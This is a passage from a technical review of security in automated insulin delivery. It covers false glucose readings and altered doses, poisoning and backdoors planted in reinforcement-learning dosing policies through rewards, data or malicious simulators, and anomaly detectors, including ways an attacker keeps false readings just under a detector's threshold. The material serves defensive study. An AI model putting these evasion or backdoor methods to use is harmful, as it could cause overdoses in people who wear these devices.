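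Overdoses, the more urgent of the two, were easier to detect than underdoses, by more than 25% in AUC. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal record. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Because AUC can't exceed 1, the underdose score must be below 0.8, whether the 25% is a relative difference or a difference in points. Given an underdose and a normal record, the detector would therefore fail to rank the underdose as more suspicious at least a fifth of the time.

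Attacks on children were harder to detect than attacks on adults. Separate models for adults and children worked best for detecting overdoses, and one general model worked best for detecting underdoses. Models of individual patients were not the best in either case, which is unexpected for an attack tailored to the individual. The logs averaged about 4,800 entries per person, which may have been too few to learn each person's habits.

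These results probably overstate the detector's performance. Niu and Lam point out that the study covered only basal insulin at night, when there are no meals or boluses to obscure the pattern. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the output of the glucose predictor, which a real attack wouldn't contain. The method also needs an accurate pump log. If the log shows the dose the controller ordered but the pump delivers a different one, the detector can use only the glucose trace.

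### Altered limits and timing inside the controller

Malicious software can change the dose before the controller sends it. In *Runtime Protection of Real-Time Critical Control Applications Against Known Threats*, Khan, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) modelled an attacker who alters the instructions or data that a pump program uses to compute a dose. The program calculates the dose from the current glucose level, its rate of change and earlier doses, so a false dose record would also distort the calculation.

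A separate monitor checks the result. It reports an attack if the new dose exceeds the maximum for a single dose, if it takes the day's total over a daily maximum, or if glucose is critically low. This check is fast because it ignores the intermediate steps of the calculation. A slower check then traces those steps to find out whether the attacker changed an input, an instruction or the final output. The monitor detected the attacks in three simulated scenarios. Khan and colleagues didn't include a simulated patient, so the experiment tested the software but not the effects on glucose.

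The monitor depends on several values that an attacker might also change. Niu and Lam cite Cooke and colleagues on attackers who raise the maximum dose or turn off the pump's alarms. If the monitor reads its limits from the same altered settings, it will allow an overdose. The daily total will also be wrong if the record of doses is wrong.

Timing is another weak point. Aliabadi and colleagues, also in Niu and Lam's review, found that an attacker could delay or drop important messages by disturbing the synchronisation between sensor and controller. Khan and colleagues assume the pump's clock works properly, so their monitor doesn't cover this. A wrong clock makes past insulin look older or newer than it is. In the example above, a controller that treated the 3-unit dose as four hours old instead of two would count 1 active unit instead of 2, and glucose would end up at 80 mg/dL instead of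 120. RL4BG would have a similar problem, because it relies on its 48 recorded doses being five minutes apart.

### Altered commands and learned policies

Apparently no one has published a test of altered commands on a reinforcement-learning insulin controller. Niu and Lam's review, which covers work up to February 2025, lists one attack on such a controller, in which Chang and colleagues attacked RL4BG by altering glucose readings. Bird and colleagues also altered glucose readings in their hardware tests. The closest work in the review to a test of altered commands is a 2022 study in which Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh made small malicious changes to both readings and commands, but they targeted anomaly detectors rather than a dosing policy.

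Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) observe in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* that altered commands have received less attention in reinforcement learning generally. They compared changes to a policy's observations with changes to its actions in five simulated robot tasks. The five algorithms they tested included soft actor-critic, which RL4BG uses. Some attacks used the policy's gradients, and others added a simple disturbance without knowledge of the network. In a task with a running robot, even the simple disturbances reduced the reward, whether they changed the observations or the actions.

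An insulin policy would probably lose some control too, but researchers can't estimate how much from the robot results because glucose responds far more slowly than a robot. The standard robot tasks also give the policy the robot's posture and motion but not its past commands, so they can't reproduce the false-record problem. RL4BG's simulator could reproduce it, and researchers would only need to change the dose the virtual patient receives and run the test twice, once with the changed dose in the policy's dose history and once with the original dose.

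## How training can plant or reduce vulnerabilities

False readings and commands reach a controller while someone is wearing it. An attacker can also make a learned controller's policy worse by altering the simulator, patient records or reward used to train it, perhaps years before anyone wears it. Security researchers call this poisoning. Developers can train a policy to be less sensitive to false data, but only within limits they choose in advance.

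### Rewards, records and simulators as targets

RL4BG's reward comes from a short formula with three constants. Changing one of them by less than 6% would lower the glucose level with the highest reward from 139 mg/dL to about 100 mg/dL, much closer to hypoglycaemia. If the developers also used the altered formula to evaluate the finished policy, the results would look good.

A badly chosen reward can plant a flaw in an insulin controller without any tampering. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used Fox and colleagues' glucose simulator as one of four tests of flawed rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version in which the flawed reward counts the cost of insulin and hospital visits, while the true reward measures health risk. A policy trained on the flawed reward saves money but does not minimise the risk. Across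 the 2022 paper's four tests, more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, so a better learning algorithm would not correct the mistake. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a safer comparison policy that imitates a PID controller. Comparing a new policy with an independent reference like this could help developers notice strange dosing.

An attacker can also change the rewards used in training. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed that changing only the rewards in a stored training set can force a learner towards a policy the attacker chose. The two learners in that study were much simpler than a neural network.

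Stored data matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from existing records instead of by trial and error. Robohub's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives of type-1 diabetes* (2023) reports on a University of Bristol study that applied this method to insulin dosing. In tests on 30 virtual patients, children spent an hour and a half more per day in the target glucose range than with a widely used commercial algorithm. Offline learning spares real patients the dangerous early stages of trial and error, but it makes the policy's trustworthiness depend on that of the records.

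*BAFFLE* (2022) showed that anyone who can alter and publish a dataset can plant hidden behaviour in a policy trained on it, without access to the system the policy will control. Conservative offline algorithms avoid actions that the data doesn't support well. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes an attack that gets around this constraint, and it notes that offline datasets often come from third parties or the public.

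A small amount of false training data can be enough to plant a vulnerability. According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, researchers have planted hidden behaviour in medical AI systems with as few as 100 to 500 false samples, whatever the size of the dataset. Five hundred CGM readings cover less than two days for one person. However, those systems included language models for clinical documents, so the figure may not apply to dosing. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes attacks on models that predict a number, which is closer to calculating a dose. In a medical example, false data amounting to 2% of the samples raised the mean squared error by 50%. Routine testing has a fair chance of catching such a general loss of accuracy.

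Wearers may supply training data too. PAINT, the controller by Emerson and colleagues, adapts to preferences that wearers express by labelling parts of their own glucose history. Malware on a phone could change those labels, though PAINT's published tests used simulated patients and feedback. Federated learning suits medical records because many participants can train a shared policy without handing over their data. But *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) showed on standard simulated tasks that malicious participants can make the shared policy worse. Because the data stays private, the organiser can't simply inspect it for tampering.

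### Backdoors in learned policies

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen input, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the policy performs normally. In an insulin controller, the trigger might be an unusual pattern of glucose readings and the hidden behaviour a large dose.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assumed an attacker who had broken into the computer that trains the policy. After each practice run, the attacker adds the trigger to a tiny share of the recorded observations and changes the rewards around them. With these changes, the expected reward in any state that contains the trigger becomes

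value = π( a⁺ | state with trigger )

where a⁺ is the action the attacker wants and the right-hand side is the probability that the policy takes it. Training maximises expected reward, so it pushes this probability towards 1, even if the action has terrible consequences. The changes leave the value of ordinary states as it was, which means that the policy still learns its real task.

The SleeperNets attack succeeded every time in all six test environments, which included two video games, a simulated motorway and bitcoin trading. The poisoned agents' ordinary performance averaged at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. An older method succeeded only 57.2% of the time on the motorway. But SleeperNets' false rewards can grow large enough to stand out. They would be fairly easy to find in RL4BG's training data, because RL4BG's genuine rewards are never positive and developers can recalculate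 them from the glucose values.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires changing the rewards or breaking into a computer. The attacker publishes a simulator that works properly most of the time but occasionally shows the trigger. If the policy then takes the target action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the policy's next few actions with random ones, which usually leads to poor results, so the policy learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

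The paper compares this attack, called Daze, with a version of SleeperNets adapted to tasks with a continuous range of actions. Higher scores mean better ordinary performance.

| Simulated task | Success of Daze | Success of SleeperNets | Score after Daze | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopping robot | 94.1% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
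| Reaching arm | 98.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Wheeled robot at a crossing | 92.3% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Robot carrying a ball | 93.2% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

SleeperNets almost always failed in the first three tasks, although its attacker had far more access. RL4BG also chooses actions from a continuous range, so the perfect results from 2024 may not apply to it. Daze worked in every task and reduced ordinary performance by at most 11%. It also worked on physical robots after training in the simulator. When the trigger was present, the robot at the crossing accelerated and crashed, and the other turned sharply and dropped its ball.

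No existing defence applies directly to Daze. Some methods look for triggers by comparing a policy's inputs with clean training data, which a developer with a malicious simulator doesn't have. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect. The simulator behind RL4BG is open source, which helps if someone reads the code. Even then, a reviewer could miss malicious code, because Daze's disturbances look much like the random variation that developers add to make policies more robust.

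None of these experiments involved insulin, and apparently no one has published a backdoor or poisoning attack on an insulin-dosing policy. The review by Niu and Lam lists no such attack. *GlucOS* does consider the threat of attack logic hidden inside a dosing model.

An insulin backdoor might be harder to plant and use than the robot results suggest. In the running, hopping and reaching tasks, the researchers added an extra input to serve as the trigger. RL4BG has no spare input, so a trigger would have to be a sequence of glucose values or doses that almost never occurs naturally. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most backdoor experiments use games or simplified tasks in which the attacker controls everything the policy observes. On the sensor link, an attacker controls only the glucose half of RL4BG's inputs, and message authentication would block a trigger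 sent by radio. But if the trigger got through, it could cause a single dose as large as a meal bolus while glucose looked normal.

### Updates after sale

A policy can also change after people start using it. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a learned system for meal doses that runs on a phone and receives updates from a cloud server. Anyone who took over that server might be able to replace every user's policy at once.

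A digital signature lets the device check that an update comes from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. The device should also reject an older version with a known fault, even if its signature is valid. Neither check shows that the training was clean, because a manufacturer that trained its policy on a malicious simulator would sign an update containing the backdoor.

In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven and colleagues compared a rewritten algorithm for Trio, an open-source controller, with the old version. They ran both on the same data from eight users, while only the old version controlled the pump. Over 736,480 calculations, the share of mismatches ranged from 0.01% to 1.22%, depending on the component. They also simulated both versions and required at least 99% of the paired glucose values to fall in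 the two lowest-risk zones of a standard clinical chart.

These tests are good at finding accidental changes, but they would probably miss a backdoor, because a well-chosen trigger would not appear in the test data. Even if the trigger did appear, 1% of a two-week comparison is more than three hours, long enough for a serious overdose.

Security fixes can introduce new risks. Screven and colleagues explain that users adjust their settings to suit an algorithm's errors. If the old version underestimated the effect of insulin, a correct version can cause overdoses until users change their settings back. Retraining a policy is a bigger change than fixing one fault, and the safety of RL4BG depended heavily on which version of the trained network its developers kept. Removing data can also be risky. *UBA-ORL* (2026) concerns backdoors activated by "unlearning", the removal of particular records'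 influence from a trained policy. A medical developer might have to unlearn a patient's records when the patient withdraws consent.

### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial training, the policy practises against an attacker. The goal is

max over π, min over ν:  E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ],  with a_t ~ π( · | ν(s_t) )

Here π is the policy, ν is the attacker in the state-adversarial decision process, a_t is the dose, and E[ … ] is the usual expected discounted reward. The minimum is taken over attackers and gives the most harmful one for a given policy. The maximum is taken over policies and gives the one that does best against its most harmful attacker.

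Researchers usually cannot find an exact solution, so they approximate it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added altered states to the stored experience that the policy learns from. Training directly against a second learning program that acts as the attacker is often unstable, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), because an unrestrained attacker creates disturbances so large that they dominate the learning. The paper addresses this by basing training on the ratio of harm to disturbance size.

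Developers more often use domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that randomisation fixes the conditions at the start of each practice run, whereas an attacker chooses a new disturbance at every step. Randomised training also usually aims for good average results, which *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns can be unacceptable when safety depends on rare cases. RL4BG's training used random meals and sensor noise, which almost never include the most harmful pattern of small errors, so it did little to reduce vulnerability to that pattern.

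#### Penalties on sharp changes in dose

Developers can also penalise a policy during training if small changes to its input cause large changes in the dose it chooses. The training objective becomes the usual reward minus a constant times the largest change in dose that any permitted alteration to the input could cause.

Training a policy to resist larger alterations does more harm to ordinary glucose control. Suppose training limits the dose change to 2% of the maximum whenever the readings change by up to 1 mg/dL. The policy can then still go from no insulin to a full meal dose as glucose rises by 50 mg/dL. If the same 2% limit has to cover changes of up to 5 mg/dL, the same increase in dose requires a rise of 250 mg/dL. RL4BG detects meals from the glucose trace alone, so such strong protection would make it respond much too weakly to food.

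#### Training with altered doses

Action-robust training prepares a policy for doses that differ from the ones it ordered. In the framework of Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, the attacker adds a change of at most ε to every action. Training a separate attacker would be expensive, so they train a second critic network that estimates the long-run reward if every later action suffers the worst permitted change. The policy then maximises

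w × (value without an attack) + (1 − w) × (value under the worst attack)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The two goals can pull the network's parameters in opposite directions, in which case the method removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. Nie and colleagues report that this improves robustness on continuous control tasks and preserves ordinary performance.

Those tasks did not include insulin. Between meals, a policy can offset extra insulin only by withholding the basal dose, which for RL4BG is about 2.3% of the maximum dose per step. If an attacker adds more than that at every step, no training can enable the policy to compensate. The policy might prepare by keeping glucose higher at all times, but that would expose the wearer to the harms of higher glucose even without an attack.

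#### Certified bounds

Adversarial training is usually tested with known attacks, and a stronger one may appear later. A certified bound guarantees by calculation that performance will not fall below a certain level under any permitted change. Kashyap and colleagues' optimisation program can provide a similar guarantee for a single decision when it shows that no permitted change raises the output to a given level.

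A guarantee for the whole loop is much harder, because each dose affects later glucose values and therefore later doses. Zhang and colleagues' general bound is too loose to be useful for RL4BG. *Certifying Lower Bounds* looks for guarantees that cover risk as well as average reward, which suits insulin dosing because a rare overdose matters more than average performance. Any such guarantee would still depend on the patient model and on how large an alteration is allowed.

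### What the glucose experiments tested

Two studies have trained robust insulin controllers in simulation, but neither tested them against an attacker who chooses the most harmful false readings.

In *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin had a program learn meal boluses while the announced carbohydrate was wrong by a random amount. Their method looks for a dose that is good enough under many possible errors. A clinician sets a threshold τ for an acceptable result. One version of the method then chooses the dose with the smallest k for which

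result ≥ τ − k × (size of the error)

holds for errors of any size. A small k means that the result gets worse only slowly as the error grows. A second version chooses the dose that tolerates the largest error before the result falls below τ.

Saday and colleagues compared both versions with STABLEOPT, a method designed for the worst error up to a fixed size. STABLEOPT did best when the developers had guessed the typical error correctly, but both new versions did better when the guess was too high or too low. This is an advantage against an attacker, because developers won't know the size of the attack in advance. But all the methods kept missing the threshold, so the total shortfall grew throughout the experiment.

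The program also had access to the true amount of carbohydrate the patient had eaten after each meal, and could use it to improve. A program under false data injection would lack this feedback, because falsified glucose readings also hide the result of each decision. The experiment treated each meal as a separate decision, so it did not test how errors build up through insulin still active from earlier doses.

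Tanzanakis and Lygeros (2023), in *Data-Driven Robust Reinforcement Learning Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, built a controller for continuous use without meal or exercise announcements. They describe the patient as

next state = f(state, dose) + d(state)

where f is the normal response of the body and d is an unknown disturbance that never exceeds a known limit. Training adds a cost that grows with this limit, and under certain conditions the resulting policy keeps glucose close to its target for every disturbance within the limit. The method is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it.

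They tested it on 44 virtual patients, 33 with type 1 diabetes and 11 with type 2. Learning took about 53 to 67 simulated days, compared with 16.5 years for RL4BG. In the final tests, meals came up to an hour early or late and contained up to 50% more or less carbohydrate than planned. Average time in range ranged from 85.9% to 88.8% across the four patient groups, with at most 0.7% of the time between 50 and 70 mg/dL and none below 50.

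These are excellent results for a fully automatic controller, but they can't be compared directly with RL4BG's because they came from a different simulator. The comparison method, which achieved 75.9% to 79.4%, learned differently but had the same extra term for disturbances in its training objective. The results therefore don't show whether the robust training helped or how it affected ordinary control. That would require testing a version without the extra term.

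The guarantee does not cover false readings, because d affects the patient's body, not the sensor. If an unannounced meal raises glucose, the readings show the rise and the controller responds. The policy receives only the current glucose level and its change over the past 30 minutes, so an attacker has few inputs in which to hide a complicated pattern of small errors. But the policy has no record of past doses, so if the reading were stuck at a high value, it would probably repeat the same large dose every five minutes. RL4BG does receive past doses, which could lead it to give less insulin.

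### The cost of robustness and its limit

Apparently no one has published an insulin controller with the adversarially robust training that Chang and colleagues called for, so its effect on time in range is unknown. Time in range might fall only slightly if the training covers only small errors. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) found that training with disturbances may even improve results under ideal conditions, at least for a simulated running robot. A trade-off is harder to avoid in glucose control, because a policy can't protect against both high and low glucose without some loss of performance.

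The conflict is easy to calculate for a constant offset, which shifts true glucose between meals by the same amount. If the offset can go in either direction, a controller with a fixed target can keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL only if the offset is at most 55 mg/dL, and an offset that large requires a target of 125 mg/dL. That leaves no margin for meals or ordinary sensor error. With larger offsets, the designer has to accept either hypoglycaemia or hyperglycaemia under attack. Most would choose a higher target, which raises the wearer's glucose every day.

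Training that covers errors of 5 or 10 mg/dL gives no guarantee against a false reading of 400 mg/dL, which is off by 330 by the time true glucose has fallen to 70. Saday and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the attacker faces no limit at all. A developer could in theory train against every value from 40 to 400, but the policy would then have to choose a dose that is safe whatever the sensor reports. In practice, it would have to ignore the sensor and deliver a fixed basal dose, as ordinary pumps did before they were connected to sensors.

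## Detecting manipulated readings

An artificial pancreas can also check its glucose readings before the controller uses them. An anomaly detector is software that flags readings outside the expected pattern. It can catch false data that message authentication lets through, such as values from a faulty sensor or a compromised phone. According to Niu and Lam, commercial products have only basic monitoring, mostly fixed limits on glucose, dose size and delivery rate. False readings within normal limits can pass these checks.

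### Comparing each reading with a prediction

Many detectors use a mathematical model of the patient to predict the next reading from earlier readings and insulin doses. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes a common version based on a Kalman filter, which corrects the model's estimate with each new measurement. The detector subtracts the prediction from the reading it receives to get a difference called the residual.

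A residual of 15 mg/dL may be normal for one sensor and suspicious for a more accurate one. The chi-squared test therefore scales the residual by its expected spread:

r = received reading − predicted reading

g = r² / σ²

alarm if g > τ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation and τ is the threshold. If the prediction is 120 mg/dL, the reading is 150 and σ is 10, then g is 9.

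If normal residuals follow a bell curve, g follows a chi-squared distribution, and the designer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. With 288 readings a day, a 1% rate produces about three false alarms daily. The table shows the trade-off for a spread of 10 mg/dL, which is similar to the average sensor error in Bird and colleagues' bench tests.

| False alarms per reading | False alarms per day | Threshold τ | Residual needed for an alarm |
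|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4 | 3.84 | 20 mg/dL |
| 1% | 2.9 | 6.63 | 26 mg/dL |
| 0.035% | 0.1 | 12.8 | 36 mg/dL |

Setting the detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more attacks. If an attacker adds 20 mg/dL to a reading, the detector has a 28% chance of flagging it at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only a 6% chance at a rate of one false alarm every ten days.

Attacks on wearers are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. At three alarms a day, a wearer would get more than 1,000 a year, many of them at night. Most people would soon ignore the alarm or turn it off, which would leave them unprotected in a real attack.

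### Small biases that last

Testing each reading separately misses evidence that appears only across several readings. One reading 10 mg/dL above the prediction means little, but an hour of such readings is suspicious. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes that using past measurements helps detect small, persistent attacks in particular.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method keeps a running total. A version that looks for falsely high readings is

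S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + r_t − b )

where r_t is the latest residual and b is a small allowance. In normal operation the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Under a constant bias larger than b, the total climbs until it crosses a threshold. With a spread of 10 mg/dL, an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 50, random errors would cause a false alarm about every three days. A constant residual bias of 10 mg/dL would set off the alarm after about 50 minutes on average. A test of single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take more than four hours.

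That calculation assumes that the residual keeps the full bias, but a Kalman filter adjusts its estimate towards each new reading. Part of the bias therefore enters the estimate, which raises the predictions and shrinks the residual. Niu and Lam describe a later filter by Tosun and colleagues that is more sensitive to constant biases. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) applies the same measure to noisy linear systems in general.

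*KnowSafe* (2023), which presents a system for preventing unsafe doses, tests a CUSUM detector on an artificial pancreas. One simulated attack was designed to do as much damage as possible quickly, but it could last only a few control cycles without detection. Another added small errors over a long time but did not change the insulin commands enough to make them unsafe.

This is encouraging, but it may not apply to RL4BG, which can order a meal-sized dose in a single cycle. A few undetected cycles could be enough for a serious overdose. Small errors were also harmless here, whereas Chang and colleagues found that changes of about 1 mg/dL harmed patients under RL4BG. With a spread of 10 mg/dL, such a change adds only about 0.01 to the average value of g. If the changes go up and down, they also largely cancel in a running total. Residual tests would catch a sudden jump to 400 mg/dL at once,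 but they are almost useless against changes this small.

An attacker who knows the detector can also stay just below its threshold. Readings consistently 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction give a g of 6.25 and never set off the 1% alarm. Each one pulls the filter's estimate up, so the false glucose trace can keep climbing. A windowed chi-squared test, which adds up g over recent readings, would catch this. Over an hour of 12 readings, the sum is normally about 12 and a 1% test sets the threshold near 26, while the attack would produce a sum of 75.

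A better-informed attacker could send the detector's predictions with a normal amount of random noise added, and every residual test would then give normal results. The readings would no longer contain any information about the wearer's true glucose. Because they would have to follow the predictions, the attacker could not hold them at 400 mg/dL, and the harm would depend on how far the predictions drifted from the true glucose level.

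### Meals that look like attacks

When someone eats without telling the system, glucose rises faster than the model predicts and the residuals stay high for a long time. An attacker can create the same pattern with false readings. Mistaking one for the other leads to the wrong dose, because only the meal requires insulin. Tosun (2025), in *Sensor Attack Detection in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, identifies distinguishing the two as one of the main difficulties of detection. The problem is worse with RL4BG, which receives no meal announcements.

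*Towards a Model-Based Meal Detector for Type I Diabetics* explains that glucose after a meal depends heavily on the person and the food, so detectors can't rely on one standard meal curve. In experiments described in *Meal Detection Algorithm Based on Continuous Glucose Measurements*, the algorithm made one or two false detections in about 50 hours. Glucose rose by an average of 10 to 30 mg/dL, depending on the patient, before the algorithm recognised a meal, and by 50 mg/dL at most. An attacker could therefore add 20 mg/dL to the readings without exceeding the normal rise before a meal detection.

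Small meals are even harder to detect. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) studies situations in which people use a system in ways its designers did not test, using a snack without a bolus as its example. The researchers turned each patient's glucose and insulin data into images and trained a neural network to tell periods with a snack from periods without one. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69% across five patients, compared with 50% for guessing. The data included only 7 to 18 snacks per patient, from which the researchers made hundreds of images. If images of the same snack appeared in both the training and the test data, the reported accuracy may be too high.

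#### A threshold that changes after meals

Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, designed a detector that temporarily raises its threshold after an announced meal. The wearer gives the time of the meal and an estimate of its carbohydrate. The time must be right, but the carbohydrate estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. For the first seven readings, or about half an hour, the threshold is

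τ(t) = ( γ + r_max(t) )² / σ²

where γ is the largest residual that the normal threshold allows, and r_max(t) is the largest extra residual that an error in the carbohydrate estimate could cause at that time. Tosun and colleagues prove that, under their model, meals then don't push the false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

After the seven readings, the software estimates the meal size that best fits the residuals. It recalculates its predictions with that size and returns to the normal threshold while the body is still absorbing the food. If the threshold stayed high for the whole meal, detection would take much longer, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping near the end.

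An eight-hour simulation tested the method on one virtual patient with a PID controller. The patient ate 75 grams of carbohydrate but announced 60. The attack began with the meal and slowly raised the sensor readings by up to 40 mg/dL. The patient's glucose became dangerously low while the sensor showed values around the target of 100 mg/dL. The software estimated the meal at 72 grams without the attack and 79 grams with it. The detector raised the alarm soon after the latter estimate.

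The test was easier than real use in several ways. The detector used the same model that simulated the patient, so the only errors were random noise and the wrong carbohydrate estimate. The simulated sensor noise had a standard deviation of only 1 mg/dL, so a bias of 40 mg/dL stands out. The false-alarm rate was 5%, which would mean about 14 false alarms a day. The method also needs meal announcements, which RL4BG doesn't use, so the wearer would have to enter them just for the detector.

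### Models, predictors and classifiers

Tosun and colleagues used a physiological model, in which equations written by experts describe how insulin and food affect glucose. Such models need little data from each patient and make the reason for an alarm fairly easy to understand, but a few equations only roughly describe a real body. Learned predictors instead fit the relationship to recorded data. They can be more accurate, but they may fail in situations missing from those records. Classifiers label a stretch of data as normal or suspicious without predicting the next reading, and some of them need labelled examples of attacks or faults.

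Niu and Lam review detectors of all these types. Turksoy and colleagues (2016) combined a physiological model with statistical methods, and Facchinetti and colleagues (2013) fitted a predictor to each patient. In 2021, Astillo and colleagues built a detector that used rules and outlier detection, and in 2022 they built another that used neural networks. Herrero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise whether glucose data came from a particular person. The table compares their results on false or faulty readings.

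| Detector | Method | Tested on | Readings to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosun and colleagues | Physiological model | 1 virtual patient | Bias rising slowly to 40 mg/dL | Detected, no rates given |
| Turksoy and colleagues | Physiological model and statistics | Data from 51 people | Sensor faults | 84.2% detected, after 2.8 minutes on average |
| Facchinetti and colleagues | Predictor fitted to each patient | 100 virtual patients and 3 people | Spikes and loss of sensitivity | Under 5% missed, under 10% false alarms |
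| Astillo and colleagues, 2021 | Rules and outlier detection | Virtual patients | Random changes of 1% to 10% | AUC from 0.54 to 0.999 |
| Astillo and colleagues, 2022 | Neural networks | Virtual patients | False sensor data | 99.2% accuracy |
| Herrero and colleagues | Classifier | Data from 226 adults | Another person's glucose data | 86.8% accuracy with 15 days of data |

The results don't show which method is best, because each study looked for something different. Turksoy and colleagues' average detection time of 2.8 minutes is shorter than the usual gap between readings, so most of the detected faults were probably obvious as soon as they appeared. A slow attack would take longer to detect.

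The performance of the 2021 detector by Astillo and colleagues depended heavily on the attack rate, which is presumably the share of readings that the attacker altered. Its AUC was 0.999 at attack rates of 50% to 90%, but fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, at rates of 10% to 30%. An attacker who changed fewer readings would therefore be much harder to catch, though the controller would also receive less false data.

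Even a highly accurate detector can burden the wearer with false alarms. One that is wrong about 0.8% of readings could raise more than two a day, so the number of false alarms per day is a more useful measure than accuracy. In a 2023 simulation study, Meneghetti and colleagues detected 91.3% of anomalies with one false alarm every ten days, but the study covered stopped insulin delivery, missed meal announcements and sensor faults rather than attacks.

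### Attacks on the detector

An attacker can try to mislead a neural-network detector with small computed changes to its input. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested this on monitors that use sensor data and commands to judge whether a controller's insulin command is safe. One type of monitor is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network. The other is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes half an hour of data in sequence.

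The researchers also trained versions of both with 12 safety rules, penalizing a network when its output conflicted with the rules. Under one rule, continuing insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The researchers simulated OpenAPS and a basal-bolus controller, with 20 virtual patients in all. The table gives F1 scores without an attack. These combine the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

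| Monitor | OpenAPS | Basal-bolus controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The attacker made small changes to the monitor's inputs. In one example, this changed a network's output from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence. Zhou and colleagues measured robustness error, the share of judgements that change when the inputs do. Training with the safety rules cut this error by up to 54.2% on average for computed changes and 22.2% for random noise.

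An attacker without access to the network had less success. Zhou and colleagues simulated such an attacker by computing the changes on a substitute network and then trying them on the real monitor. The robustness error of the ordinary LSTM stayed below 0.23, about half its level under full access. Training with rules lowered the error to less than a tenth of its original value.

The paper says this improvement came without a loss of accuracy, but the table shows that the LSTM's score without an attack fell by 0.07 with OpenAPS and 0.05 with the other controller. A 54.2% reduction also leaves nearly half of the error. The rules rely on the same readings as the network, and those readings may be false.

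These attacks targeted only the monitor. To harm a wearer through false glucose readings, an attacker would have to find values that cause an overdose and that the monitor also classifies as normal, which is harder than achieving either alone.

### Differences between patients

A detector can protect some people much better than others. In a 2025 study of glucose forecasts for 12 patients, Elnawawy and colleagues trained a detector on all the patients' data. It caught a larger share of the false readings for a patient whose glucose was usually normal than for one whose glucose was often too high or too low. For the second patient, a false high reading looked much like a real one. Such a detector would give less protection to people with unstable glucose, who may need it most.

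The researchers' remedy, risk profiling, is to choose the training data more carefully. They first simulate an attack on every patient and calculate its risk at each moment:

risk = severity × (forecast without attack − forecast under attack)²

The severity is 64 if the attack changes a low glucose forecast to high, and 32 if it changes a normal forecast to high. Less dangerous errors get smaller values. The software then groups patients by how their risk changes over time. The detector trains only on the less vulnerable group, which here had three patients.

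Two of the detectors improved clearly. Recall, the share of false readings they caught, rose in relative terms by 27.5% for kNN, which compares each sample with similar past ones, and by 16.8% for OneClassSVM, which learns a boundary around normal data. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell by 5% for kNN and rose by 7.5% for OneClassSVM. A third detector, based on neural networks, already caught every false reading and continued to do so with 75% less training data.

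Data from three people worked better than data from all 12, which is a little surprising. This is probably because more regular glucose gives the detector a narrower definition of normal, but that could also cause more false alarms for people whose glucose varies a lot. The researchers chose the severity values without advice from clinicians and tested only one attack method, which pushed readings into the high range. A slow bias within normal limits might give quite different results.

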